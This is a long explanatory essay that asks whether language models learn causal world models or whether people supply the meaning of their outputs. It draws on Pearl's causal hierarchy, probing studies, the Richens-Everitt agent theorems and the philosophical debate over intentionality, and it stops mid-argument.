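# Do language models understand causes, or do people supply the meaning?

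## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. If someone asks what happens when a hand lets go of a ball, the model replies that the ball falls. It usually answers correctly about kicked and thrown balls too. It gives these answers because developers repeatedly adjusted it to fit an enormous body of text, much of it written by people who had seen balls fall. No programmer gave it a rule about gravity. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what the model's correct answers are evidence of.

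One view is that the language model is right about the ball because training has given it an internal model of causes. The people who wrote the text lived in a world where things drop when nothing holds them up, and their sentences reflect this. The language model is far too small to memorise everything they wrote, so to predict it well, it may have to recover some features of that world, such as objects, their weight, and the effect of a hand holding them up. Yildirim, a psychologist, and Paul, a philosopher, present this view as speculation in *From task structures to world models* (2023) and concede that it takes "a leap of faith".

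The other view is that training has given the model associations among words. "Ball", "let go" and "fell" often appear together in human writing, and the model reproduces that pattern. Someone sees a ball fall and writes a sentence about it, the sentence becomes part of the training text, and training on that text sets the model's billions of numbers. On this view, the model's link to real balls is so indirect that people supply most of the understanding, both the people who wrote the sentences and the person who reads the reply. This view is compatible with the model having rich inner structure. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which draws on Wittgenstein's account of meaning as social practice, allows for internal world models and calls them artifacts "whose significance depends entirely on human interpretation and uptake".

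A model's correct answer about a ball is consistent with both views. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box all ten times. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", which left the physics the same, GPT-4 preferred the cube on the sphere in eight of ten tries. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, given the patterns of its training text, a method that works for common phrases and gets worse for rare ones. That would be pattern matching, which means answering by similarity to the whole content of earlier cases, including irrelevant wording. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows why one has to examine how a model produced its answer as well as the answer itself.

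### What training does to a model

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main phase of training, pretraining, developers feed it real text and have it compute a probability for every token that could come next, given the ones before:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A good model assigns much of the probability to words like "fell" after "She let go of the ball and it". The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "fell", the penalty is about 0.7 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01. An optimisation program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it calculates, to reduce the penalty slightly. It repeats this on further stretches of text, across trillions of words. The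 trained model approximates how likely any continuation is, given any context. As Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, it is not a table of stored completions.

The model calculates its prediction in many layers. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer then revises the lists, mixing in information from the other tokens. The list for "it" in the sentence above contains nothing specific to that sentence at first, but some layers later it may contain information about the ball. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model computes new activations for every input, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. If a model has anything like a picture of the situation it is answering about, the activations are the place to look for it.

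Pretraining produces a program that continues text but is not much use for conversation. Developers therefore train it further on example exchanges, and then on human feedback. People rank alternative replies, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter for politeness to a neutral predictor. Human feedback also changes the standard of success, because a rater can mark down a reply for being false, whereas pretraining penalises a continuation for being unlike the text.

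Current models do not learn from text alone, either. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and preference data for reinforcement learning. It lists no video, so the model may have processed many photographs of balls but no footage of a ball falling.

A language model's training objective rewards good predictions but does not specify how the model makes them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a model cannot understand anything about balls because it only predicts the next word. The argument leaves out later training and mistakes the objective that shaped the model for a full description of what the model does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that people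 who say a model "just" predicts words have no good reason to stop there, since by the same reasoning it does not even predict words and only crunches numbers.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of argument against attributing understanding to language models. The argument from superfluity is that prediction training already explains the coherent text, so talk of belief or understanding adds nothing. The argument from exclusion is that only a different history, such as growing up among speakers, could produce understanding. The superfluity argument looks weak, because explaining why a skill arose does not explain what mechanism now carries it out. The exclusion argument rests on a claim about where meaning comes from, and no fact about word prediction will refute it.

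The training objective still matters. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that the task a system has to perform has a lasting effect on its behaviour, and that next-word prediction has had such an effect on language models. The argument is modelled on older work in cognitive science. If it is right, GPT-4's trouble with spheres and cubes is to be expected.

### World models and representations

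"World model" has many meanings in this literature. Building on Yildirim and Paul, Millière and Buckner define it minimally as a structure-preserving, behaviourally efficacious representation of the entities, relations or processes in a system's environment. "Structure-preserving" means that relations among the inner states mirror relations among the things they represent. For example, if the states for a ball at the ankle, the waist and the shoulder lie in that order along some direction in the activations, they preserve the order of the heights. With enough ingenuity, one can find such correspondences almost anywhere, so the definition also requires the representation to be "behaviourally efficacious", meaning that the system's success at its task depends on the correspondence.

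Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the idea into something testable. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. There are two ways to get from the real living room to a dot on a floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark where the robot is. Or one can take the camera image, run it through the first part of the robot's network, and read the position off the activations with a simple formula. If both routes give the same dot, the network contains a world model. In symbols, for any state of the room w,

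φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

where φ is the person's marking of the plan, α the camera, f₁ the first part of the network and g the formula. The formula g is a mapping, a rule that matches internal states to things in the world, and Li and colleagues insist that it be simple. With no limit on g, it could do all the work itself and the definition would cover everything. They also ask that no equally simple formula do the job on the raw input. For language this is a serious hurdle, because bare counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough picture of geography and social structure.

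Perfect answers are not enough to meet the definition. Li and colleagues point out that one could write a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and few people would say that it has a model of the game. The definition also doesn't require foresight. A network that keeps an accurate floor plan qualifies even if it can't predict what would happen if somebody moved the sofa. A world model that can predict what would happen if something were changed from outside is a causal model, which is a much stronger kind of model.

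The definition also uses the term "representation". Millière and Buckner report that philosophical theories have settled on two main conditions for an internal state to count as one. The information condition requires the state to reliably carry information about what it represents. The use condition requires that information to help guide the system's behaviour, so that changing the state would change the behaviour in a way that makes sense.

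Their example comes from grammar. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. The question is whether the model represents the subject as plural. To test whether the information is present, researchers collect activations from many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and train a probe on them. A probe is a small separate program that learns to identify one fact from the activations, here whether the subject is singular or plural. If it does well on sentences it has not seen before, the activations contain that information. But the model might not use it to choose the verb. So researchers also make an activation edit, which is a deliberate change to the activations, such as erasing only what distinguishes singular from plural. They then check whether the output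 changes to match. In experiments that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing that information damaged the model's ability to make verbs agree.

A model can have an internal representation without using it, so the two conditions are distinct. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models formed internal representations of the structure of a small made-up world from the prompt but could not reliably use them. The paper does not call an unused representation a world model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar set-up. The prompt is a string of fruit names produced by a random walk between neighbouring points on a hidden grid or ring, and the model has to infer the layout and then do a different task on it. As the title indicates, a few worked examples can get the model to use the previously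 unused representation, a difference that a probe alone would have missed.

Even together, the two conditions don't account for the possibility of error. A frog's brain has a state that flies, and sometimes bees, set off. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Most theories account for error by appealing to the state's function, which is to detect flies because natural selection kept it for that purpose. In a language model, training would have to take the place of natural selection. Once such a theory has established what a state is supposed to track, editing activations can help diagnose errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural". If changing the activations to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably represented the subject as plural, which led to the wrong verb.

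### Seeing a kick, kicking, and imagining no kick

The usual standard for judging whether a model of a ball is causal comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The levels apply to the ball as follows.

| Level | Question about the ball | Notation |
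|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | Somebody has kicked the ball. How likely is it to roll? | P(rolls \| kick) |
| Intervention (doing) | If someone steps in and kicks it, how likely is it to roll? | P(rolls \| do(kick)) |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | It was kicked and it rolled. Would it have rolled without the kick? | P(rolls without kick \| kick, rolled) |

The questions about seeing and doing sound alike, and a made-up case shows how far apart the answers can be. Half the balls in a park lie on hard ground and half in mud. A kicked ball rolls 90% of the time on hard ground and 10% of the time in mud. Children prefer hard ground, and kick 80% of the balls there and 20% of those in the mud. An observer who only watches will find that 74% of kicked balls roll, because a kick is also a sign of hard ground. Now somebody walks through the park and kicks balls regardless of where they lie.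 Half of them roll. To get that figure from observations one has to know that the ground matters, and average over it:

P(rolls | do(kick)) = Σ P(rolls | kick, ground) × P(ground) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The arithmetic is simple once we assume that the ground affects both kicking and rolling, but that assumption did not come from the count of kicks and rolls. This is why Pearl says that passive observation alone, however much there is, cannot answer a question about intervention.

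Experiments have a limit of the same kind. Suppose an experimenter kicks some balls at random and leaves others alone, and half of each group rolls. Perhaps kicks make no difference, because half the balls are on a slope and roll anyway while the rest are stuck. Or perhaps kicks affect every ball, because half roll only if kicked and the other half roll only if left alone, since a kick wedges them against a kerb. The experiment has the same result in both cases. Yet a ball that was kicked and rolled would have rolled without the kick in the first case, but not in the second. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the general relation as underdetermination, meaning that the facts at one level don't settle the facts at the levels above it.

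In 2018 Pearl took this to mean that systems fitted to data were stuck at association. He has since revised that view for language models, telling the science journalist Dana Mackenzie in the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023) that the restriction no longer holds because their data is text, which may itself contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. For example, people write down what happened when they acted on something. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. So a correct answer to a question about interventions or counterfactuals does not by itself prove that the system has a causal model.

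### Three questions about one answer

The dispute over the ball combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the model tracks the situation, meaning that its activations carry the fact that the hand has opened and its reply depends on that fact. Probes and activation edits provide direct evidence on this, and the best-known positive result concerns Othello-GPT, a small network that learned a board game from lists of moves. The second is whether what the model tracks is causal, so that it would correctly predict the result of an outside change that no text had described. The third is what makes "ball" in the reply refer to balls, where reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about. The classic difficulty here is the grounding problem, the worry that a system that only relates words to other words never connects them to things.

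Familiar objects show that an answer to one of these questions need not carry over to the others. The robot vacuum's floor plan tracks where the robot is but contains no information about causes. A physics textbook correctly describes what happens when people kick balls, but nothing in it tracks any particular ball. A video game's physics engine can compute the effect of any kick on a round object, but the people who make and play the game decide whether that object is a football or a small moon.

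The same holds for arguments about language models. An activation edit that changes the model's output from "the ball falls" to "the ball stays in the hand" would be good evidence of tracking, but it would give a sceptic about reference no reason to change their mind. Showing that the model's words inherit their meaning from human speakers would not show that anything inside the model keeps track of the hand. Someone who argues that a model cannot track a falling ball because it has never seen or touched one is using a position on reference to settle a question that a probe and an edit could test.

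## The view that good prediction requires a model of causes

The best-known argument that language models learn causes starts from the training task. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Sutskever argued that to compress the statistical patterns in text, a system has to work out what in the world produces them. The world includes the writers, so the system would have to learn about people's thoughts and feelings as well as about physical objects. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, also quotes him calling text "a projection of the world".

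Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the same argument by comparing the models with a person writing. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 radio interview, he said that a writer in mid-sentence draws on more or less everything they have ever learned to pick the next word. "To do auto-complete properly, you have to understand how the world works," he said. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he gave GPT-4 a riddle. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 correctly advised repainting only the blue rooms. The question is causal because the answer depends on what happens to a yellow wall that nobody repaints. But as with the box and the ball, a right answer doesn't show how GPT-4 arrived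 at it.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a harder case. A student interviews a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then answers, and somebody posts the transcript. To predict the answer, a system has to predict how the professor will interpret the question, what the professor knows, and how they will apply it. If the answer is new, the system can't have copied it. In one respect its task is harder than the professor's, because it has to predict a particular person's answer and the professor only has to give one.

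Falling objects illustrate the argument. People have written about dropping things on Earth, on the Moon and in space stations. A system that had learned only that "let go" goes with "fell" would be wrong about the space station, where the ball stays beside the hand. It could learn separate associations for space stations and the Moon, but what happens also depends on the object. A feather drifts down on Earth but drops as fast as a hammer on the Moon, which has no air. A hundred kinds of object and ten places make a thousand combinations, and people have probably written about only some of them. A system could instead learn how much air slows each object, how quickly dropped things speed up in each place, and how thick the air is there. Those 120 facts and a rule for combining them would cover all thousand cases.

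The rule for falling objects also covers quantities. A ball dropped from height h in a vacuum takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g is the rate at which falling things speed up. On the Moon g is about 1.6 metres per second squared, so a ten-metre fall takes about 3.5 seconds. A system that had learned the formula could complete a sentence about that fall even if nobody had ever written about it.

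The argument's weak point is the word "well". It shows that a causal model would help a predictor, but training only lowers the average penalty. Suppose that one sentence in a million describes something falling in an unusual place, and that a causal model would cut the penalty on the deciding word from 4.6 to 0.1. The average penalty over all sentences would fall by 0.0000045. Training would still favor a causal model, but many easier improvements would lower the average more. How far any actual model has got is a separate question, which researchers have disputed for years. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, specialists in language processing split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

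### Maps, orreries and simulators

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, gives a more careful version of the argument in his lecture *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024). In his account, a story starts with the world in some state, which changes according to rules of physics and social life, not of language. The writer then describes some of what happens. To predict the next sentence, a system could infer which states fit the text so far, work out what could follow from them, and put that into words. Given "She let go of the ball over the pond, and", it would infer that the ball is above water with nothing holding it, work out that it will fall, and predict a splash. Andreas calls this method "maybe the only way to really, really, really reliably do language generation".

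Andreas doesn't conclude that language models work this way, and he opens the lecture with an example of one failing. In an old story-comprehension example, Janet wants to buy Jack a toy top, and Penny tells her not to because he already has one. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continued Penny's speech with "He will get a top" and then had Janet say she would get Jack a top. The continuation stayed on topic and had the right person speaking next, but it didn't fit with Jack already having a top. Newer models handle this example correctly, though Andreas says similar mistakes are not hard to find.

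The more useful part of the lecture is his account of what could count as a world model. He treats it as a matter of degree and ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. In his first example, a map of the solar system shows which planet is largest and how far each one is from the Sun. The map is better than a list of memorised answers because it can be used to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, but it can't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves little planets around a little sun, can show this, and a user can wind it forward to the next eclipse. But the sizes of the orbits are built into the metal, so to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, someone would have to take the orrery apart and recompute them. A simulator can handle the swap because it computes the motions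 from the forces.

The same ranking works for a ball.

| Kind of model | What it might be for a ball | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | A plan of the park showing the ball, the slope and the pond | How far is the ball from the pond? | Where will the ball be in two seconds? |
| Orrery | A clockwork toy that lowers a small ball just as a real one falls on Earth | How long after release does the ball land? | What if somebody kicked it halfway down? |
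| Simulator | A program that computes the motion from the ball's mass and the forces on it | Would it have landed in the pond if nobody had kicked it? | Anything the equations leave out, such as whether a dog will fetch it |

Only the simulator is a causal model. The orrery predicts what comes next as long as nobody interferes, and the floor plan in Li and colleagues' robot vacuum is a map. Each step up the ranking also requires more, since a simulator needs far more computation than a map, and someone has to specify the starting conditions.

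Sutskever and Hinton seem to be describing simulators. Andreas places language models much lower. He puts them "somewhere between maps and orreries" when they generate ordinary text, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. He said this in August 2024, shortly before companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering, so his placement may already be too low. Mitchell similarly compares the rough geography that researchers find in word statistics to a map, and a model's record of who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation.

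Mitchell also notes that maps, orreries and simulators are useful only to someone who can read them. With an orrery, for example, a person turns the crank and sees that the planets are in line. This complicates the dispute about meaning, because if a network contains a map, some other part of the network has to read it. She says that what plays that role is poorly understood, in brains as well as machines.

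### The flag and the ball

The argument from prediction also faces an objection that more data and larger networks don't remove. Suppose a park keeper records every minute whether a flag is moving and whether a ball is rolling. The flag moves half the time, and the ball rolls exactly when the flag moves. The flag's mechanism might push the ball, or wind might move both without the flag affecting the ball.

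| Quantity | Flag's mechanism pushes the ball | Wind moves both |
|---|---|---|
| Flag moves and ball rolls | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flag is still and ball is still | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(rolls \| flag moves) | 1 | 1 |
| P(rolls \| do(flag moves)) | 1 | 0.5 |

The two parks differ only in the last row. If somebody waves the flag by hand, the ball always rolls in the park where the mechanism pushes it. In the windy park, waving the flag doesn't affect the wind, which blows half the time, so the ball rolls half the time.

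A predictor trained on the keeper's log does best by giving the flag a 0.5 probability of moving, at a penalty of about 0.69 per entry, and then predicting the ball with certainty, at a penalty of zero. This is true in both parks, so training doesn't favor either explanation, however long the log is. The predictor can predict the log as well as possible and still have no information about what happens when someone waves the flag.

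A medical network that Mitchell describes had much the same problem. Researchers trained it to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs, and it did well on pictures like those it had learned from. But photographs that included a ruler were more likely to show malignant lesions, and the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Rulers did help predict malignancy in that collection, but putting a ruler next to a harmless mole doesn't make the mole malignant, so a network that relies on rulers will make mistakes when somebody does this.

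The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) credit it to Bareinboim and colleagues (2022). The theorem states that complete knowledge of the probabilities of everything one could observe is almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. "Almost always" means that exceptions exist, but a causal system picked at random has zero probability of being one. The theorem allows cases like the kicked balls on hard ground and in mud, where an assumption about causes made the observations sufficient.

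### What text contains that the keeper's log does not

The usual reply, which changed Pearl's mind about language models, is that text, unlike the log, includes reports of what happened when people did something. Suppose that some entries read "A child grabbed the flag and waved it, and the ball", followed by "rolled" or "stayed put". In the windy park, half of these entries end in "rolled" and half in "stayed put". A predictor that gave "rolled" a probability of 0.99 whenever a flag moved would incur a penalty of 4.6 on half of them and almost nothing on the rest, about 2.3 on average. A predictor that gave each ending 0.5 would have an average penalty of 0.69. In the other park, "rolled" is always right, so the confident predictor does better. The reports therefore distinguish the two parks, and ordinary next-word training pushes the predictor toward the right answer in each.

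This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which applies to a system that has only observations, while a predictor trained on text has more than that. People are in a similar position, since most people who know that the Moon causes the tides learned it from teachers and books rather than by testing it.

Still, a predictor can learn only so much from reports, because people test only some things and are more likely to write about surprising results. If children in the windy park mostly wrote about the times the ball rolled, a predictor would learn that "rolled" is the usual ending and overestimate the flag's effect. A predictor could also learn how sentences about children and flags end without learning anything that would help it answer a question about sawing through the flagpole. Critics who call language models "causal parrots" think that something like this usually happens,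 and that the models recite causal sentences people wrote.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation, on records of an expert who first experimented to find out which variables influenced which, and then used the findings to reach a goal. When the agents later acted for themselves, they experimented as the expert had, and found and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could do something similar when the prompt contained a few worked examples of experiments, with explanations.

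On this account, a system needs the habit of waving the flag to see whether it pushes the ball, and it can pick up that habit by reading about people who did this. It doesn't have to know the answer in advance, but it must be able to act when the question comes up. A chatbot that can only reply in text would have to ask someone to wave the flag, whereas a language model with access to a computer can run experiments on software directly. The reply therefore shows that passive training can teach a way of discovering causes, but not that a model which answers straight away has already discovered them.

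### What an agent must have learned if it succeeds

Richens and Everitt, two researchers at Google DeepMind, assume that a system already performs well and ask what it must have learned, regardless of how its developers trained it.

In their set-up, the environment consists of variables that influence one another, such as wind, flag and ball. An agent sees some or none of these variables and makes a choice, and its score depends on the choice and the environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score. A local intervention then changes the environment by applying a fixed rule to a variable, regardless of the other variables. For example, the rule might set the variable to a value, shift it or flip it. The agent knows what the change is but cannot retrain.

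Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses optimally under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, its choices determine the causal structure behind its score, including the probabilities. This holds for almost all tasks that meet their assumptions, and the exceptions again have zero probability. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate causal model, which may miss weak causal links. While the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find choices with low regret after any such change.

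Their proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best choice switches, as the flag and ball can illustrate. An agent bets on whether the ball will roll or stay put, winning 3 points for a correct bet on rolling and 1 point for a correct bet on staying put. Betting on rolling is then better when the probability of rolling is above 0.25. Now somebody forces the flag to move with probability p, and otherwise pins the ball to the ground. If the flag's mechanism pushes the ball, the ball rolls with probability p, so a perfect bettor switches to "rolls" at p = 0.25. If wind moves both, the ball rolls with probability 0.5 × p, so a perfect bettor switches at p = 0.5. An onlooker who knows the payoffs can divide 0.25 by the switching point to recover P(rolls | do(flag moves)), which is 1 if the flag's mechanism pushes the ball and 0.5 if wind moves both.

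If the bettor makes small errors, the onlooker's estimate will be slightly wrong. For example, a bettor that switches at 0.3 instead of 0.25 loses at most 0.2 points per bet, and the onlooker estimates 0.83 when the true value is 1. In both cases, the bets encode a fact that no one could determine from the keeper's log.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent's choice has no effect on the environment. Richens and Everitt give prediction tasks as an example, and a text predictor meets the assumption during pretraining because its guess about the next word doesn't change the text. In conversation, however, a reply affects what the user does next. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to cases like this but have not proved it.

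The theorem's difficult assumption is robustness, which means low regret under local interventions on every variable that matters to the score, including variables the agent never sees. Pretraining rewards good prediction on text like the training text, which is a much weaker requirement. The medical network had low error on familiar photographs and would have failed under the simplest intervention on the ruler. So the theorem supports a narrower claim than Sutskever's, that a predictor needs a causal model if its predictions are to stay good when someone changes the world. Whether language models predict that robustly has to be tested. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, though it would be less complete.

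The theorem also doesn't show how a system could become robust. Richens and Everitt point out that no training reward can teach a causal structure that the training data doesn't determine. A predictor trained only on the keeper's log can't learn to bet well after someone takes hold of the flag, because the log is the same in both parks. A predictor also trained on text about the children might learn to do so.

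### The 2025 theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result in which the goals vary instead of the environment, and the agent does affect the world. The environment has finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the complete state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as fetching the ball, carrying it up the slope and kicking it into the pond, where n is the goal's depth. On each goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

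Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a kick makes a ball roll 90% of the time and the agent handles goals of depth 51 as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.06. If δ is 0.5, the bound rises only to about 0.085. So even an agent that often fails must encode a fairly accurate model if it can complete long sequences of steps at all. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a kick bursts the ball once in ten thousand times, an error of 0.01 would be a hundred times the true probability, and the agent need not have learned that a kick can burst the ball.

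The outsider gets the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent could be told to kick the ball 50 times and choose, with its first move, whether to aim for at most 40 rolls or more than 40. A competent agent will pick whichever outcome is more likely. Raising the threshold until the choice changes shows roughly how often the ball rolls. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

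The recovered model is causal in a limited sense, because it covers the effects of the agent's own actions but not how things that change at the same time affect each other. For example, a robot in the park might have only one relevant action, switching on a large fan, after which the flag moves and the ball rolls. It can achieve every goal open to it without knowing whether the flag pushes the ball or the fan moves both. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. They add that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Under the definition Millière and Buckner build on, a world model has to contribute to the system's success, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the agent has one.

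This theorem doesn't cover pretraining, because a pretrained predictor assigns probabilities to words and has no goals to achieve. If it were treated as an agent, it would most naturally compare to what Richens and colleagues call a myopic agent, whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action. They proved that even optimal choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about P. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor has a model, but this isn't evidence that it lacks one, because predicting the next word of a story may well depend on knowing where the story is going.

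The theorem comes closer to the language models that companies now train to carry out long tasks with tools. The 2025 proof requires an agent to see the complete state of its environment, which these models rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals. These assumptions are more realistic, but someone still has to show that an agent succeeds across the required goals in its particular environment. A language model that reliably completes long programming tasks may have met that standard for software, but it would have to meet it separately for balls.

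## The view that readers supply the meaning

Even if a language model met the conditions of these theorems for balls, so that an onlooker could recover an accurate causal model from its choices, one could still ask why the word "ball" in its replies would be about balls, or about anything. Some philosophers and linguists answer that it is about balls only because people interpret it that way.

The usual vocabulary for this view goes back to the philosopher John Searle. In philosophy, intentionality means being about something. A person's thought of a ball has original intentionality (Searle called it "intrinsic") because it is about the ball whether or not anyone interprets it. The word "ball" on a shopping list has derived intentionality because it is about balls only through the thoughts of whoever wrote the list. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić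 (2026) quote Searle's 1980 remark that "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality".

Derived meaning is enough to explain much of the text that machines put together. When a station sign announces a late train, its words get their meaning from the engineers who decided which record each phrase would report. Stone and Stojnić point out that chatbots work differently. When a chatbot writes "the ball falls", no engineer has chosen those words or linked them to a record about a ball. If the words have a derived meaning, it probably comes from the people who wrote the training text or from the person who reads the reply.

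In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that readers supply the meaning. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen land, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send back the sort of praise that such messages usually get, and the islander takes this as a friend's opinion. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks for help. *Denotation Without Answerability* retells the story and describes the octopus as useless at this point.

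The bear example is no longer a good prediction of what chatbots can do. A current chatbot will usually give sensible advice about bears, since developers trained it on far more text than two islanders could exchange. But Bender and Koller's point about the small talk doesn't depend on the octopus making mistakes, because the islander was the one who connected the word "catapult" with a catapult, even when every reply was suitable.

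Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, makes a similar point about how people learn words. Somebody who has never seen a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, can learn something about it by reading that it resembles an oboe. This works because the reader already knows some of the words and has lived among people who play and listen to music. A person who knew every word only by its relations to other words could not begin to learn what any of them meant. Durt thinks a language model is in this position. It computes relations within text, and speakers of the language interpret the results as meaningful. He grants that these relations can make up for a remarkable amount of what the model lacks, because they come from text that people used in real situations.

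### Bats, boots and intentions

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the most detailed recent argument for this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. This is a stronger claim than that a chatbot doesn't understand what it writes.

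Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to argue that meaning requires intentions. A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes she has seen the animal, but the thing in the window is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

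The meaning of many other words depends partly on what the speaker intends. At 130 centimetres, Malik is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, so "Malik is quite tall" could be true or false depending on the comparison the speaker has in mind. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.

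Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to words that seem to have only one meaning. Marks and sounds have meaning only by convention, and communities could have adopted different conventions. In Britain "There is something in the boot" can be about a car, whereas in Canada it is about footwear. So a speaker has to intend to follow one set of conventions rather than another. The speaker can't choose freely, though, because someone in Toronto has no reason to expect listeners to look in the car.

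These intentions don't have to be conscious. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts having led her to speak. So their claim about language models is partly about what happens inside the models. An internal state that corresponds to one meaning and explains the model's words is close to what Millière and Buckner require of a representation, so researchers can look for one with probes and activation edits.

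Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no meaning inside the model to find. They point out that the program that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency and often cuts words into meaningless pieces. The network then processes numbers that stand for those tokens, and the same kind of network could process numbers that stood for proteins or brain scans. They also compare how a person, Sita, and a model each give directions from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in New York, to New York University. Sita recalls what she believes about the F train and says it, whereas the model computes which token is likely to come next.

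The contrast is uneven, because it describes Sita by her beliefs and the model by its arithmetic. A description of Sita as a mass of neurons that trigger one another wouldn't mention the train either. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. It also matters little that tokens don't line up with words. Speech reaches a listener as an unbroken stream, and Stone and Stojnić note that "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". The listener's brain has to find the words, and a network's later layers might do the same.

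### The gate and the panel

Some philosophers hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. On that view, a model that always used "and" correctly would mean *and* by it, whatever its intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of an AND-gate, a device that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. "And" follows the same pattern in logic, since "The ball is round and red" is true only if both halves are true. But the ones and zeros could equally be bright and dim lamps, or high and low voltages in an electrical panel, which makes no claims. They conclude that the pattern amounts to *and* only if the things it joins are already claims, which on their view a model's sentences are not.

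The problem goes further than their example, because one can interpret the same circuit as a different logical word.

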